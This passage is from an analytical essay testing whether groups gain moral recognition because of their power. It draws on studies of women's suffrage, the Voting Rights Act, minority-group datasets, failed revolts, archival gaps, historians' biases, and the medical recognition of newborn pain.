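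States that gave women the vote may already have had politicians who listened to women. An earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), checks for this in three ways. Child mortality was not already improving, relative to other states, just before the laws passed. States' characteristics in 1900 did not predict when they would adopt women's suffrage. And the effect was similar in states that chose suffrage and in those that had it imposed on them by the Nineteenth Amendment. The last check is particularly useful because legislatures that did not want women to vote were presumably not already planning to serve women's interests. However, the amendment took effect in all of those states at once, so the effect there could reflect something else that happened around 1920.

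Miller's results concern how other people responded to the vote, so they avoid counting the vote itself as power. Politicians can ignore voters who are unlikely to punish them, but in this case they did not. However, some of the early successes were later reversed, according to Morgan-Collins (2018), who studies the electoral impact of women's suffrage.

Women also had some power before they could vote. Large organizations such as the General Federation of Women's Clubs had been lobbying for years, and Congress created a federal Children's Bureau in 1912, when most American women still could not vote. Suffrage seems to have increased the influence women already had. The lives it saved were those of children, who gained no power themselves, so in their case the study is evidence that a powerful ally can help a group without power.

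### The Voting Rights Act and the money that followed

Until 1965, seven southern states required people to pass a literacy test to register to vote, and white registrars used it to turn away Black applicants whatever their education. Of the 33 Black complainants a federal commission heard from in Alabama in 1958, ten had college degrees, and six of those had doctorates. The Voting Rights Act abolished the tests. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from 33.8 to 56.5 percent in those seven states and from 60 to 71.4 percent in the four southern states without tests.

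Cascio and Washington (2014), in *Valuing the Vote*, asked whether the new voters' communities then received more money from their state governments. The difficulty is that a great deal else was changing in the South at the time, including the integration of schools. They therefore combined three comparisons:

- the same county before and after the act
- counties with many Black residents and counties with few
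- states that had literacy tests and states that did not

The third comparison matters because state money was already shifting toward heavily Black counties throughout the South before 1965. The act's effect is the additional shift in the states that lost their tests.

The figures in Cascio and Washington (2012), a draft of the article, show the size of that shift. Over twenty years, each additional percentage point of Black population in a county went with an extra 0.43 percent in state money per resident. The average county in the literacy-test states was 29 percent Black, so it gained

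29 × 0.43 ≈ 12.4 percent.

Turnout rose in the same places, and a 1 percent rise in turnout brought roughly 0.94 percent more in state transfers. Nearly three-quarters of these transfers paid for education. The share of Black teenagers enrolled in school also rose in the counties that gained, which suggests that those counties did not spend all the extra money on white schools.

Before the act, turnout in heavily Black counties had followed similar paths in the two sets of states over four presidential elections. Money had also followed similar paths, but the only earlier observations are from 1957 and 1962, so it is harder to be confident that those paths would have stayed similar without the act. Cascio and Washington got much the same result when they allowed for school desegregation, Black political activism and the redrawing of legislative districts.

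The new voters gained this influence without first gaining office. No southern state had a Black governor in these years, and Black legislators were few, but white politicians were competing for Black votes. George Wallace, who had called for "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, said at his 1971 inauguration that the state belonged to Black and white alike. Others went on talking like segregationists while quietly delivering roads and schools to Black neighborhoods. Wallace's new language fits Baker's idea that values change after inclusion, but a politician who needs votes has a strong reason to sound sincere. The budgets show that Black southerners' interests had begun to count in practice, but not whether anyone in the governor's office thought they mattered in their own right.

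A right can also mobilize the people who resent it. *Black Empowerment and Whites' Mobilization* compares voter registration rates by race between 1960 and 1980. In counties subject to the act's special provisions, both Black and white registration rose more where the Black share of the population was larger. Counting only new Black voters would therefore overstate the electoral power the act gave them, since that power also depends on how many people vote on the other side.

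The opposition may have done physical harm. In *Political Power and Mortality*, Venkataramani, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) studied the act's extension in 1975 and found that deaths fell among children under five. At other ages, mortality fell among younger non-white adults and older non-white women but rose among whites and older non-white men. They point to stress and retaliation by people who felt their status threatened. So *b* can take more than one value even for one law in one country.

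### Why dates do not settle the direction

Knowing whether rights or power came first does not by itself show which caused the other, because people act on what they expect. Households pile up sandbags before a river floods, and someone who knew only the dates might conclude that sandbags cause floods.

In 1921, Congress behaved like those households. Women throughout the country had just gained the vote, and nobody yet knew how they would use it, when Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for the health of mothers and infants. Miller quotes a historian who thought the main force behind the act was "fear of being punished at the polls". A researcher who measured women's power by how they voted would conclude that the concession came before the power. The same problem arises on a larger scale in Russia. Unrest surged after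 emancipation, but the tsar had freed the serfs partly because he feared a revolt.

It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and credit power alone for a right that depended partly on an earlier, smaller concession. For example, a court might forbid the police to break up meetings, and that ruling might make it possible for a group to organize in 1960 and win the vote in 1965. Someone who records only the final victory will miss the ruling and conclude that power came first.

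The history of Black voting in the South, much of which Cascio and Washington recount, alternates in this way for more than a century:

1. After the Civil War, the Fifteenth Amendment gives Black men the vote. Black southerners gain school funding and civil rights laws.
2. From 1890, southern states take the vote away with literacy tests, poll taxes and other devices. Black registration stays below 10 percent for half a century, and Black schools lose much of their funding.
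3. The Supreme Court strikes down two of the devices, in 1915 and 1944.
4. From 1962, civil rights groups register 700,000 new voters across the South in two and a half years.
5. In March 1965, Americans watch on television as peaceful marchers from Selma, Alabama, are beaten. President Johnson sends a voting rights bill to Congress and signs it five months later.
6. Politicians begin to court the new voters. In 1982 Senator Strom Thurmond, who had led the filibuster against the Civil Rights Act of 1957, votes to extend the Voting Rights Act.

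A historian who started in the 1860s would see a right bring influence, while one who started in 1962 would see organized people win a right. The events of the 1890s support both interpretations. Black southerners lost the vote because they were too weak to defend it, and then lost school money because they could no longer vote. Selma is hard to classify because the marchers had the power of organization, but the sight of people who could not protect themselves moved the television audience.

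### Could power still come first?

Defenders of the power claim can accept every result in this section. Power might win a group its first concession, which might then give the group more power to press its next demand. This feedback would make power more important. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, a one-unit outside boost to a group's power raises its recognition by 0.67 units, compared with 0.5 without feedback.

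Feedback is equally consistent with the rival view, so the existence of a loop does not show what usually starts it. With the same numbers, an outside boost of one unit to recognition, perhaps from a religious revival, eventually raises recognition by 1.33 units. If such boosts are as common and as large as outside boosts to power, the boosts to power account for only a fifth of the differences in recognition between groups.

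To find out what starts the loop between power and recognition, researchers would need records that begin well before a group's first gain. They would have to measure the group's de facto power every few years, using things like wages, ability to strike and access to weapons. They would then have to compare this with a measure of recognition that does not overlap with power, such as whether people who abuse the group's members are punished.

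To test whether power or recognition comes first, researchers would need two kinds of outside events. The first changes a group's power without directly changing opinions of it, as when an epidemic makes labor scarce. The second changes recognition without any prior change in power, as when a distant court or legislature imposes a right on a place that did not want it. If power usually comes first, the scarce laborers should gain recognition, while rights imposed on behalf of weak groups should tend to have little practical effect, as was largely true of the Baltic serfs' freedom. If recognition can come first, some of those weak groups should gain power and then win more rights.

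Few historical events change a group's power without also changing what others think of it. Arnsbarger (2023) asks whether women's work during the First World War affected political support for giving them the vote. The war is a promising test because it created demand for women's labor regardless of what congressmen thought of women. Yet in a 1920 government survey, 77 percent of manufacturing firms rated women's work at least as satisfactory as men's. War work may have given women bargaining power, but it may also have persuaded employers and legislators that they had underestimated women. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to find places where women's labor became indispensable but opinions of women did not improve.

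## Groups and struggles missing from the record

To test whether powerful groups gain recognition more often than weak ones, researchers must first choose which groups to include. The history of one dataset, Minorities at Risk, shows how much that choice can matter. The political scientist Ted Gurr began the dataset in the 1980s. It followed ethnic and religious minorities that had organized politically or suffered discrimination, and it became a standard source for research on ethnic conflict.

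### From 288 groups to 1,202

The list suited its original purpose of tracking groups in danger of conflict or abuse. It was a poor basis for general claims about ethnic groups, because groups that organize or suffer discrimination are also more likely to fight. There was no reason to list a minority that lived quietly and whose neighbors left it alone, so using the list to estimate how often minorities rebel would give too high a figure.

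Its successor, All Minorities at Risk (AMAR), uses social criteria instead of political ones. People must belong to the group mainly by descent, members or outsiders must consider membership important, and members must share and preserve some cultural features, such as a language or a religion. The group must also have at least 100,000 members or make up 1 percent of a country's population. These rules produced a list of 1,202 groups, of which 911 were new. The other 291 correspond to the 288 groups in the old dataset.

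Birnir, Laitin and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the AMAR (All Minorities at Risk) Data*, drew a random sample of 100 new groups and had enough money to code 74 of them. They weighted each coded group by the number of groups it stood for. For example, they coded 15 of the 147 new groups in sub-Saharan Africa that each make up less than 2 percent of their country's population, so each of the 15 counts as 9.8 groups.

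Leaving out groups that control the government, the two sets of data compare like this:

| Measure | Minorities at Risk | Weighted AMAR sample |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that have rebelled since 1945 | 61.7% | 28.8% |
| Groups whose rebellion reached at least small-scale guerrilla activity | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| Average political grievance (0 to 3) | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| Average economic grievance (0 to 2) | 1.29 | 0.58 |

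The apparent effect of grievances on rebellion changed too. In the old data, economic and cultural grievances had almost no relationship with whether a group had ever rebelled. In the new sample, an additional point on either grievance scale was associated with an increase of about 17 percentage points in the chance that a group had rebelled. This relationship was hard to see in the old data because they underrepresented groups with few grievances and no history of rebellion.

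The old data suggested that groups in more ethnically diverse countries were more likely to rebel, but this relationship all but disappeared in the new sample. Birnir and colleagues use two imaginary countries to show how an incomplete list of groups can create a misleading relationship like this. Country X has 10 groups, of which 2 are violent, and Country Y has 100 groups, of which 10 are violent. Suppose a list includes all the violent groups but only some of the peaceful ones, so that it has 8 groups from X and 20 from Y. On this list, 25 percent of X's groups (2 of 8) and 50 percent of Y's (10 of 20) are violent, so groups in Y look twice as likely to be violent as groups in X. The true figures are 20 percent for X and 10 percent for Y, so groups in Y are actually half as likely to be violent.

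These are simple correlations that Birnir and colleagues say need much more testing, and the new sample is small. An earlier count by the political scientist James Fearon found only 11 rebellions among 539 groups that Minorities at Risk had left out, which suggested that nearly all the groups the old list missed were peaceful. The averages in the table imply that about one in six of the new groups had rebelled. That estimate rests on only 66 groups, but if it is roughly right, the old list missed many struggles too.

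Neither dataset was built to test the power claim, but a researcher who used the old one to test it would have the same problem. Suppose one quiet minority got schools in its own language because a minister thought it fair, and another asked politely and got nothing. Both would be missing from the data, so the researcher would learn only what happens to groups that attract attention. The grievance scores have a related weakness, because they measure only the grievances a group expresses, and a group too frightened to complain scores zero.

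### When the cause decides who survives

A wider list still omits groups that no longer exist. Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* describes a similar problem in cross-country studies, even those that include every existing country. If the supposed cause also affects which countries survive, studying only the survivors misrepresents its effect.

Waldner and Smith use the example of the political resource curse, the theory that oil keeps autocrats in power. They argue that on the Arabian Peninsula, though not elsewhere, oil affected which territories became sovereign countries. Suppose a ruling family with oil could keep its own state, while a similar family without oil lost its land to a neighbor. A list of today's countries would include the oil-rich autocracy but not the oil-poor one. Oil and autocracy would then be correlated even if oil did nothing to keep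 autocrats in power. When Waldner and Smith corrected for this, the effect of oil on the survival of autocracies was negligible.

They describe the error as a form of *collider bias*. A collider is something that two other things both affect. Looking only at cases where the collider took one value can create a false relationship between them. For example, a restaurant can survive because of good food or a good location. Among surviving restaurants, those in bad locations tend to have good food, because otherwise they would have closed. A tourist might wrongly conclude that a bad location improves the cooking.

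A group's survival can depend on both its power and its recognition. A people that can't defend itself, and that nobody else cares about, is the most likely to be killed or scattered. Recognition can also remove a group from the list peacefully, through assimilation. French Protestants who fled to England in the seventeenth century married into English families until few people thought of their descendants as a separate group, so AMAR's criteria would exclude them. To correct for such losses, researchers need to know why particular groups disappeared, just as Waldner and Smith needed to know how the Arabian states were created.

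### A hundred groups, half of them weak

Suppose that power makes no difference to recognition. Of 50 powerful groups, 20 gain recognition and 30 do not, and the same is true of 50 weak groups. The rate is 40 percent for both. The record of the powerful groups is complete, but some of the weak ones are missing:

| What is missing | Weak groups recorded as recognized | Weak groups recorded as unrecognized | Apparent rate |
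|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 20 unrecognized groups, which conquerors destroyed | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 15 recognized groups, which never had to struggle | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All 35 of these groups | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Half of each kind, by chance | 10 | 15 | 40% |

Suppose 20 of 50 weak groups gain recognition, the same 40 percent rate as powerful groups. If conquerors destroy 20 of the unrecognized weak groups and no record of them survives, a researcher will find a 67 percent rate for weak groups and may conclude that power is a handicap. If instead 15 of the recognized weak groups are missing because no chronicler mentioned them, the researcher will find a 14 percent rate and conclude that power nearly triples a group's chances.

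When both kinds of loss happen together, their effects nearly cancel out. The apparent rate is 33 percent, fairly close to the true rate, although 35 of the 50 weak groups are missing. So the number of missing cases is a poor guide to the size of the error, or even its direction.

Knowing how many groups are missing from the record can still set limits on the error. If a researcher finds 5 recognized and 30 unrecognized weak groups, and knows that another 15 existed, the true rate of recognition is between 5/50 and 20/50, or 10 to 40 percent. This is one reason to list groups before learning anything about their struggles.

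The record can also omit powerful groups that fought and gained nothing. If it omitted 20 of the 30 such groups, powerful groups would appear to succeed 67 percent of the time. Baker's choice of cases is open to this error because most of them are large gains for excluded groups.

### Revolts that won nothing

A group that can burn crops and kill officials has power in the sense used here, even if an army later defeats it. If historians treat every defeat as proof that the rebels were weak, no revolt can count against the claim that moral recognition follows power. The fair method is to judge a group's power by what it could do before anyone knew how the revolt would end.

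In June 1381, rebels from Kent and Essex entered London and killed the archbishop of Canterbury. King Richard II, who was 14, promised to abolish serfdom and had clerks write out charters of freedom. He canceled the charters within weeks, once the danger had passed, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict.

English serfdom did fade over the next century or so. Historians often attribute much of this to the shortage of workers after the Black Death, which allowed peasants to leave a harsh lord for a better one. If they are right, peasants gained more from the labor shortage than from marching on London. But in much of eastern Europe, where labor was also scarce, lords later tied peasants more tightly to the land.

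The German peasants who rebelled in 1524 and 1525 also demanded an end to serfdom. The princes' armies crushed them, killing perhaps 100,000 people, and most of the survivors gained little. The revolt was one of the largest popular uprisings in Europe before the French Revolution, so a study of how people win rights through threats should include it.

In the British Caribbean, enslaved people launched major revolts in Jamaica in 1760, Barbados in 1816, Demerara (now part of Guyana) in 1823 and Jamaica again in 1831. Only the last came shortly before emancipation. After the 1760 revolt, Jamaica passed harsher laws, and Britain had no national campaign against the slave trade for another 27 years. The Demerara revolt may have contributed to emancipation more gradually. A colonial court condemned a British missionary, John Smith, for his supposed part in it, and his death in prison outraged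 people in Britain. Some of this influence, like that of the 1831 revolt, came through sympathy for a white missionary.

In August 1831, four months before that last revolt began, Nat Turner led one in Virginia in which enslaved people killed about 55 white people. The state legislature then debated ending slavery gradually, decided against it, and restricted Black preaching and religious meetings. Troops suppressed both revolts, but emancipation followed the later one.

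The Jamaican revolt involved tens of thousands of people rather than dozens, which fits the power claim. But Virginia's lawmakers were deciding about their own property and neighbors, while most members of Parliament owned no slaves and lived an ocean away. Two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered more. The Virginia debate also shows that fear can make people consider emancipation without bringing moral recognition, since many delegates who wanted to end slavery also wanted to remove Black people from the state.

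Failed revolts show that power is not always enough, but it may still make recognition more likely. Suppose 10 out of 100 populations that revolted gained their freedom within ten years, compared with 2 out of 100 that did not revolt. Ninety percent of the revolts failed, but revolting made freedom five times as likely. To estimate this effect, a researcher needs to count both the failed revolts and the places where no one revolted, which historians have much less reason to describe.

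### What the archives leave out

Most of what we know about Turner's motives comes from a pamphlet by Thomas Gray, a white lawyer who interviewed him in jail. Many rebels left less than that. Cirone and Spirling's *Turning History into Data* distinguishes several reasons records are missing. Fires and floods destroy some records at random, which leaves less evidence but doesn't necessarily bias what remains. Other gaps are systematic. Clerks seldom wrote down the daily lives of peasants, poor or remote districts kept fewer records, and governments concealed embarrassing facts. Some groups were deliberately left out, and archivists call the resulting gaps "archival silences".

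The historian John Bushnell found that many serf women in some Russian provinces refused to marry, a struggle that nearly disappeared from the record. He pieced it together from household inventories, landlords' papers and petitions asking the authorities to make the women comply. The women's reasons are mostly lost. Their refusal hurt landlords, who wanted serfs to have children, but a researcher looking for riots would have missed it.

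Missing records also affect the timing reading of the power claim, that power comes before recognition. Cirone and Spirling borrow a warning from paleontology, where the oldest known fossil of a species is almost always younger than the species itself. Likewise, the earliest recorded protest probably came after the first protest. Governments usually keep their laws more carefully than the complaints of people who couldn't write, so a reform may appear to come before any struggle even though people had been struggling for years.

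*Silencing the Past* (1995), by the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, is the best-known study of such gaps. He argued that silences enter history at four points: when people create sources, when they collect them into archives, when they tell stories from them, and when they decide which stories matter. People with more power have more influence at every point.

Trouillot's main example is the Haitian Revolution, which he said was unthinkable to most Europeans even while it was happening. In 1790 a French colonist wrote to his wife that the slaves were obedient and a revolt was impossible. When news of the revolt reached Paris the following year, some politicians refused to believe it because they did not think slaves could organize on such a scale. They looked for royalists or foreign agents who might be behind it. Later historians often left the revolution out or made it seem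 unimportant. Trouillot complained that even Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist with good reason to be interested in a revolt of the oppressed, barely mentioned it in *The Age of Revolution*.

Haitians also silenced each other. Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born officer, went on fighting the French in 1802 after the general Henry Christophe had gone over to them. Christophe later changed sides again and had Sans Souci killed. When he became king, he built a palace called Sans Souci near the site of the killing, and visitors to Haiti now know the name from the palace. Trouillot suggested that Christophe chose the name partly to erase the memory of his rival.

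Two objections limit the argument. First, newspapers reported the revolution and C. L. R. James published a full history of it, *The Black Jacobins*, in 1938, so it was never missing in the way that a destroyed people is. Second, slaveholders passed harsh laws and kept militias because they feared revolt. Trouillot answered that they could imagine runaways and murders but not an organized movement capable of founding a state.

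If Trouillot is right, general histories have underrated the clearest case of enslaved people freeing themselves by force, so the written record is biased against the power claim. But his account also complicates threat models, which depend on rulers recognizing when they are in danger. Rulers who think a revolution is impossible will not offer concessions to prevent one. Haiti's victory also did not quickly win it recognition from other governments. France recognized its independence only in 1825, in return for a huge payment to the former colonists, and the United States waited until 1862.

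### Choosing among historians

Even where good histories exist, historians disagree about what happened and why, so social scientists have to choose among their accounts. Lustick (1996) argues in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* that this choice introduces a bias of its own, because social scientists tend to find the accounts that match their theories more convincing.

Researchers can easily make this mistake with British abolition. Someone who expects economic interests to prevail can rely on Eric Williams, someone who expects moral campaigns to prevail can rely on Seymour Drescher, and both can cite their source accurately. Suppose a researcher studies ten reforms, and historians of each are evenly divided over whether power or persuasion explains it. By choosing the historians who favor power each time, the researcher could report that power explained all ten.

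Historians' beliefs can also affect statistical studies. The Soviet historians who compiled the chronicle of Russian peasant unrest, for instance, had political reasons to look for class struggle. Comparisons between districts would still be sound if they exaggerated it equally everywhere, but could be wrong if they searched harder in provinces that were important in Marxist accounts.

Knowing the outcome creates another bias. *Reading History Forward* (Møller 2020) describes how researchers who begin with an outcome look for events that help to explain it and ignore those that don't. One example is the Ghent system, in which unions run unemployment insurance. Countries with this system had high union membership after 1960, and researchers inferred from this later effect that left-wing parties had created the system to strengthen the unions. But data going back to 1900 showed that the system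 had no effect on membership before the Second World War, and that social liberal parties had been its main supporters.

His other main example, medieval parliaments, is closer to the power claim. Popes and then kings first summoned representatives because this helped them to govern. Their subjects later learned to use the assemblies against them, which gave the subjects more power and eventually restrained kings. Social scientists have often explained the origin of parliaments by the strength of the nobles, clergy and townspeople who sat in them. Møller, who once made this argument himself, now thinks it is a mistake to explain how parliaments began by the purpose they later served.

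A researcher looking back from 1833 for the cause of British emancipation will soon find the Jamaican revolt, but may overlook several earlier revolts, from 1760 onward, that brought no emancipation. Anyone who includes those revolts will have to ask what was different about the last one.

Møller's main remedy is to read widely in the work of historians before settling on a hypothesis, treating them as a source of explanations as well as facts. The researcher can then test the most promising explanations on new evidence. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *The Ulysses Principle*, recommend choosing sources by fixed criteria, named after the hero who had himself tied to a mast so that he could not follow the sirens. Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited* lists five such rules for evidence:

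- Rely mainly on historians and archaeologists, not on other social scientists.
- Prefer recent work to old work.
- Check that the historian's definitions match one's own.
- Use specific concepts instead of loose ones.
- Give page numbers, so that others can check.

The rule about recent work reflects how quickly opinions can change. Scholars once called both ancient China and medieval Europe feudal. Later scholars rejected the term for China, then for Europe. Some now accept it for Europe again if it is carefully defined.

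These rules can conflict, since an old book may use the definition a researcher needs. They also assume that historians are less biased than social scientists, which is only partly true. Marxist historians of the English Civil War saw its religious sects as an expression of class hostility, but later historians have found much more varied beliefs in those sects. A preference for new work might replace the assumptions of one generation with those of another.

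*Feet of Clay?* (Møller 2020) argues against journals asking historians to check such research, because historians value detail and would be too hard on any attempt to generalize, and those from one school would be too hard on work that relied on another. Lustick proposes studying the disagreements among historians directly, which can also provide more observations than a handful of events. But historians read each other and use the same archives, so ten books on abolition are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

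Incentives may be the biggest obstacle. Møller also wrote Broadstreet's article, in which he says that journals and readers reward clear findings and admits that he still struggles to follow his own advice.

None of these rules can recover what nobody wrote down. For that problem, Cirone and Spirling recommend deciding in advance which records a study will cover and diagramming how the outcome might have affected which records survived. This makes the gaps easier to see, though they concede that researchers often don't know what a complete record would contain. The AMAR team is now developing software that uses text to fill in information on groups the team has not yet coded. That should greatly reduce the labor of coding, but the software will work best for groups that somebody wrote about.

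### Gods, ancestors and sacred animals

Histories of moral progress can also leave out beings that people used to care about. Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the popular idea of an expanding moral circle depends on counting every group that enters the circle and forgetting those that have left it, often because writers no longer believe those beings exist.

Gods are the most striking example of a group that has lost standing. Ancient Greeks gave them land, food and works of art, and took their wishes seriously in politics. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and heard him complain that Athens neglected him. The Athenians accepted the story and made amends. The dead have also lost standing. Families once fed their ancestors and guarded their tombs, and rich people paid for prayers to be said for them forever. Nineteenth-century painters used a brown pigment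 made from ground-up Egyptian mummies, and modern courts restrict how long the dead can control property.

The usual objection is that people changed their minds about facts, not about morality. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people deserve no praise for not killing witches once they stop believing in them. In a forum discussion that guzey started, one reader imagined islanders who worship a volcano god and a sea goddess. When they discover that the volcano god is dead, they stop sacrificing to him, but they would start again at once if he returned. The reader argued that the islanders' moral circle has not narrowed, because the god still has a place in it.

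Another reader replied that if changes in factual belief don't count as moral change, perhaps the circle has not expanded much either. Campaigners for animals spend a lot of effort arguing about what animals' brains can do, and campaigners against racism have had to refute false beliefs about other races. The distinction between factual and moral change matters less for the claim that recognition follows power, because if factual beliefs move people to grant recognition, that supports a rival explanation.

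Gods are poor evidence either way. If they don't exist, they never had any power, but people believed they could send plagues and ruin harvests, and much of the worship looks like an attempt to prevent this. When people stopped believing that the gods existed, they also stopped believing in their power, so we can't tell which belief had mattered. A better test would be a god whom people still believe in but no longer fear. Gwern thinks many modern believers no longer fear their gods. In Iceland, for instance, concern for elves may delay a building project but does not stop it. This fits the view that regard depends on perceived power, though a few examples can't show how common the pattern is.

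Gods also had powerful human allies. Roman emperors tried several times to revive the failing oracles, and later emperors outlawed them. Some of the change in how people treated the gods therefore reflected who controlled the state.

Ancestors provide a somewhat better test because everyone agrees that they once existed. They can do nothing to the living, so if people honored them for their own sake, power is not necessary for recognition. But many societies believed that the dead could bless or punish their descendants. A man who tended his father's grave could also hope that his son would do the same for him. These motives make it hard to tell how much people cared about the dead themselves.

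Sacred animals seem to be an even more promising case. A snake or a cow has the same capacity for pain, and about as little power over people, whether or not they consider it holy. If people treat it well while it is sacred and badly once it no longer is, neither its power nor evidence about its sentience can explain the difference. Gwern asks what would happen to India's cows if the country abandoned Hinduism.

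But an animal can be sacred without receiving moral recognition. Ancient Egyptians associated ibises and cats with gods, and they also bred them in large numbers to kill and mummify as offerings. These offerings honored the god and did not benefit the animal. A historian would have to show that people had cared how an animal felt before treating the end of its sacred status as a loss of moral recognition.

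In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) accepts some of Gwern's examples but argues that a shrinking circle can be progress if it drops things that have no welfare. Ruiz also separates the circle's width, meaning who counts at all, from its depth, meaning how much they count. Women, for example, seldom counted for nothing, and most of their gains came from counting for more. A dataset that records each group only as recognized or unrecognized would miss such gains, as well as the losses of groups that still count but for less than before.

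The essay's most useful evidence about power may come from newborn babies, who gained legal protection without gaining any power. Early Roman law required fathers to kill a badly deformed child at once. The empire later banned infanticide, although the Christian writer Tertullian complained that people broke the law with impunity. Today almost every country treats killing a newborn as a serious crime. This change did not require new evidence that babies suffer, because parents already knew that a crying baby was in distress. Religious teaching is a plausible cause, as are greater wealth and contraception, which left fewer parents with a child they could not feed.

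## Scientific evidence of sentience and the problem of dating it

For much of the twentieth century, many doctors doubted that a crying baby was in distress, though parents may never have doubted it. As late as the mid-1980s, surgeons in good hospitals opened the chests of premature babies who were paralyzed but awake. Professional bodies then changed their policy within about two years. The babies had gained no power in that time, so their case looks like a good test of whether evidence of sentience brings recognition.

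The test depends on when the evidence became good enough. If that happened in 1917, doctors ignored it for seventy years, and a defender of the power claim can say that evidence alone changes little. If it happened in 1987, doctors acted on it almost at once.

### How doctors came to doubt infant pain

Until the late nineteenth century, people commonly believed that children felt pain more intensely than adults, according to AVMA's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001), an American veterinary association's report of a lecture. As scientists began to study how embryos and nerves develop, doctors came to think that infants felt it less. The two views probably overlapped. *Babies Don't Feel Pain* (Chamberlain, 1999) traces the medical view that newborns are insensitive to pain back to journal articles from 1848 and 1852, soon after surgeons began to use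 ether.

Chamberlain wrote as a campaigner, and some of the evidence is weak, such as men's reports of remembering their circumcision as newborns. The history of early experiments is more useful. In 1917 the psychologist Mary Blanton observed newborns at Johns Hopkins University. Pinpricks on the wrist made half the sleeping babies move a hand and forearm. When someone drew blood from a baby's big toe, the other foot came up and pushed at the ankle. Blanton concluded that newborns had more complex reflexes and instincts than scientists had thought, which does not amount to concluding that they felt pain.

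In the 1920s, researchers in Chicago stuck needles into babies' cheeks, thighs and calves. Over the first twelve days of life, the babies reacted more and needed less stimulation to react, as if their sense of pain were gradually developing. But all the mothers had received anesthetic drugs during labor, so the youngest babies may have been the most heavily drugged.

Myrtle McGraw of Columbia University published the most influential experiments in 1941. She pricked 75 children with a blunt safety pin at intervals from birth to the age of four. Some newborns did not respond, but most cried and moved their bodies, sometimes with a local reflex. McGraw inferred that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was too immature for newborns to tell where a pain came from, and that sensation was dull for the first week or so. Gizmodo quotes Kanwaljeet Anand, the doctor who later did most to overturn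 this view, objecting that a pinprick is a minor injury that may not damage any tissue, so it is a poor guide to the effects of surgery.

Blanton and McGraw both saw newborns move defensively when someone hurt them. They disagreed mainly about what the movements meant, so a historian cannot date the evidence just by finding out when someone first collected it.

Surgeons also had a practical reason to accept McGraw's conclusion. Radhakrishnan (2024), in *Surgery, gynecology, obstetrics, and pain*, explains that surgery on newborns became more common after the Second World War, and that anesthetics that were safe for adults turned out to be risky for babies. *Fetal Pain*, a medical review from October 2026, adds that many clinicians in the 1980s justified withholding painkillers by the risks of opiates, not by evidence that newborns felt nothing. A surgeon who thinks a baby feels pain may still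 withhold a painkiller for fear that it would kill the baby. Surgery without anesthesia is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears.

That excuse became harder to make in 1981, when two researchers showed that opiate anesthesia could be safe for premature babies, but practice was slow to change. The usual test case is an operation to tie off a blood vessel near the heart that should close by itself after birth. According to *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a report from the 1980s found that 77 percent of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant, either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anesthetic.

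### Jeffrey Lawson and the 1987 trial

Jeffrey Lawson was one of the babies who had this operation without an anesthetic. Surgeons cut him open from the breastbone to the backbone and pried his ribs apart while a drug kept him still. When his mother, Jill Lawson, found out, the anesthesiologist told her that nobody had ever shown that premature babies feel pain. She wrote dozens of letters asking the hospital to review its policy, and the *Washington Post* published her story in 1986. Many more news reports followed, "because every mother knew that babies feel pain", according to *Why is pain in children ignored?*, a 2013 Oxford University Press blog post.

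Meanwhile, Anand was studying the same operation in Oxford. *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants* (2019) reprints the summary of his trial, which he published with Sippell and Aynsley-Green in 1987. All 16 premature babies in the trial received nitrous oxide and curare, which paralyzes the muscles. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller.

The babies who did not receive fentanyl released significantly more adrenaline and other stress hormones, and their blood sugar rose more. They also broke down more muscle protein on the second and third days after surgery and had more trouble with circulation and metabolism. The trial included only sixteen babies, but because they were assigned at random, such consistent differences are hard to explain by anything except the fentanyl.

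The trial showed that surgery without a strong painkiller harmed the babies' bodies. It did not show that they felt anything, because stress hormones can rise in someone who is unconscious. Anand was clear about this limit. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a reprint of a review from the previous year, brought together the evidence available by then:

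- The nerve connections that carry sensation to the cortex form between 20 and 24 weeks of pregnancy.
- Newborns' stress responses to surgery were three to five times as large as adults', though shorter.
- In one experiment, 90 percent of circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours, compared with 16 percent of uncircumcised babies. A similar experiment found no such changes in babies who had received a local anesthetic.

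Anand and Hickey then wrote that these data could not show whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do, but they concluded that humane considerations should apply to newborns just as strongly.

In September 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors should use the same medical criteria for newborns as for older patients when deciding whether to give anesthesia. It said that a newborn's age and apparently immature cortex were not sufficient reasons to withhold it, and that relatively safe drugs were now available.

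The policy followed a newspaper campaign, a randomized trial and several years of progress in safe anesthesia, and we can't tell how much each contributed. The campaign was a form of power, but one held by the parents rather than the babies.

British critics of Anand's research included a tabloid and members of Parliament, some of whom accused him of torturing babies. The General Medical Council investigated and cleared him, according to Radhakrishnan. The accusation makes sense only if babies can suffer, so these critics apparently already believed that they could, at a time when many doctors still doubted it.

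### Several dates for one discovery

Stricter evidence came later. In 2006, two research groups measured blood flow in newborns' brains and found that painful stimuli activated the part of the cortex that handles touch, as *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain* recounts. A historian could therefore choose from at least six dates:

| What "established" means | Date | Compared with the policy of September 1987 |
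|---|---|---|
| People commonly believe it | Before the late nineteenth century | About a century earlier, or more |
| Newborns defend themselves in an experiment | 1917 | 70 years earlier |
| A randomized trial shows that painkillers prevent harm | 1987 | The same year |
| A review in a leading journal assembles the evidence | November 1987 | Two months later |
| Instruments detect a response in the cortex | 2006 | 19 years later |
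| Somebody proves that newborns have experiences | Not yet | The policy did not wait for it |

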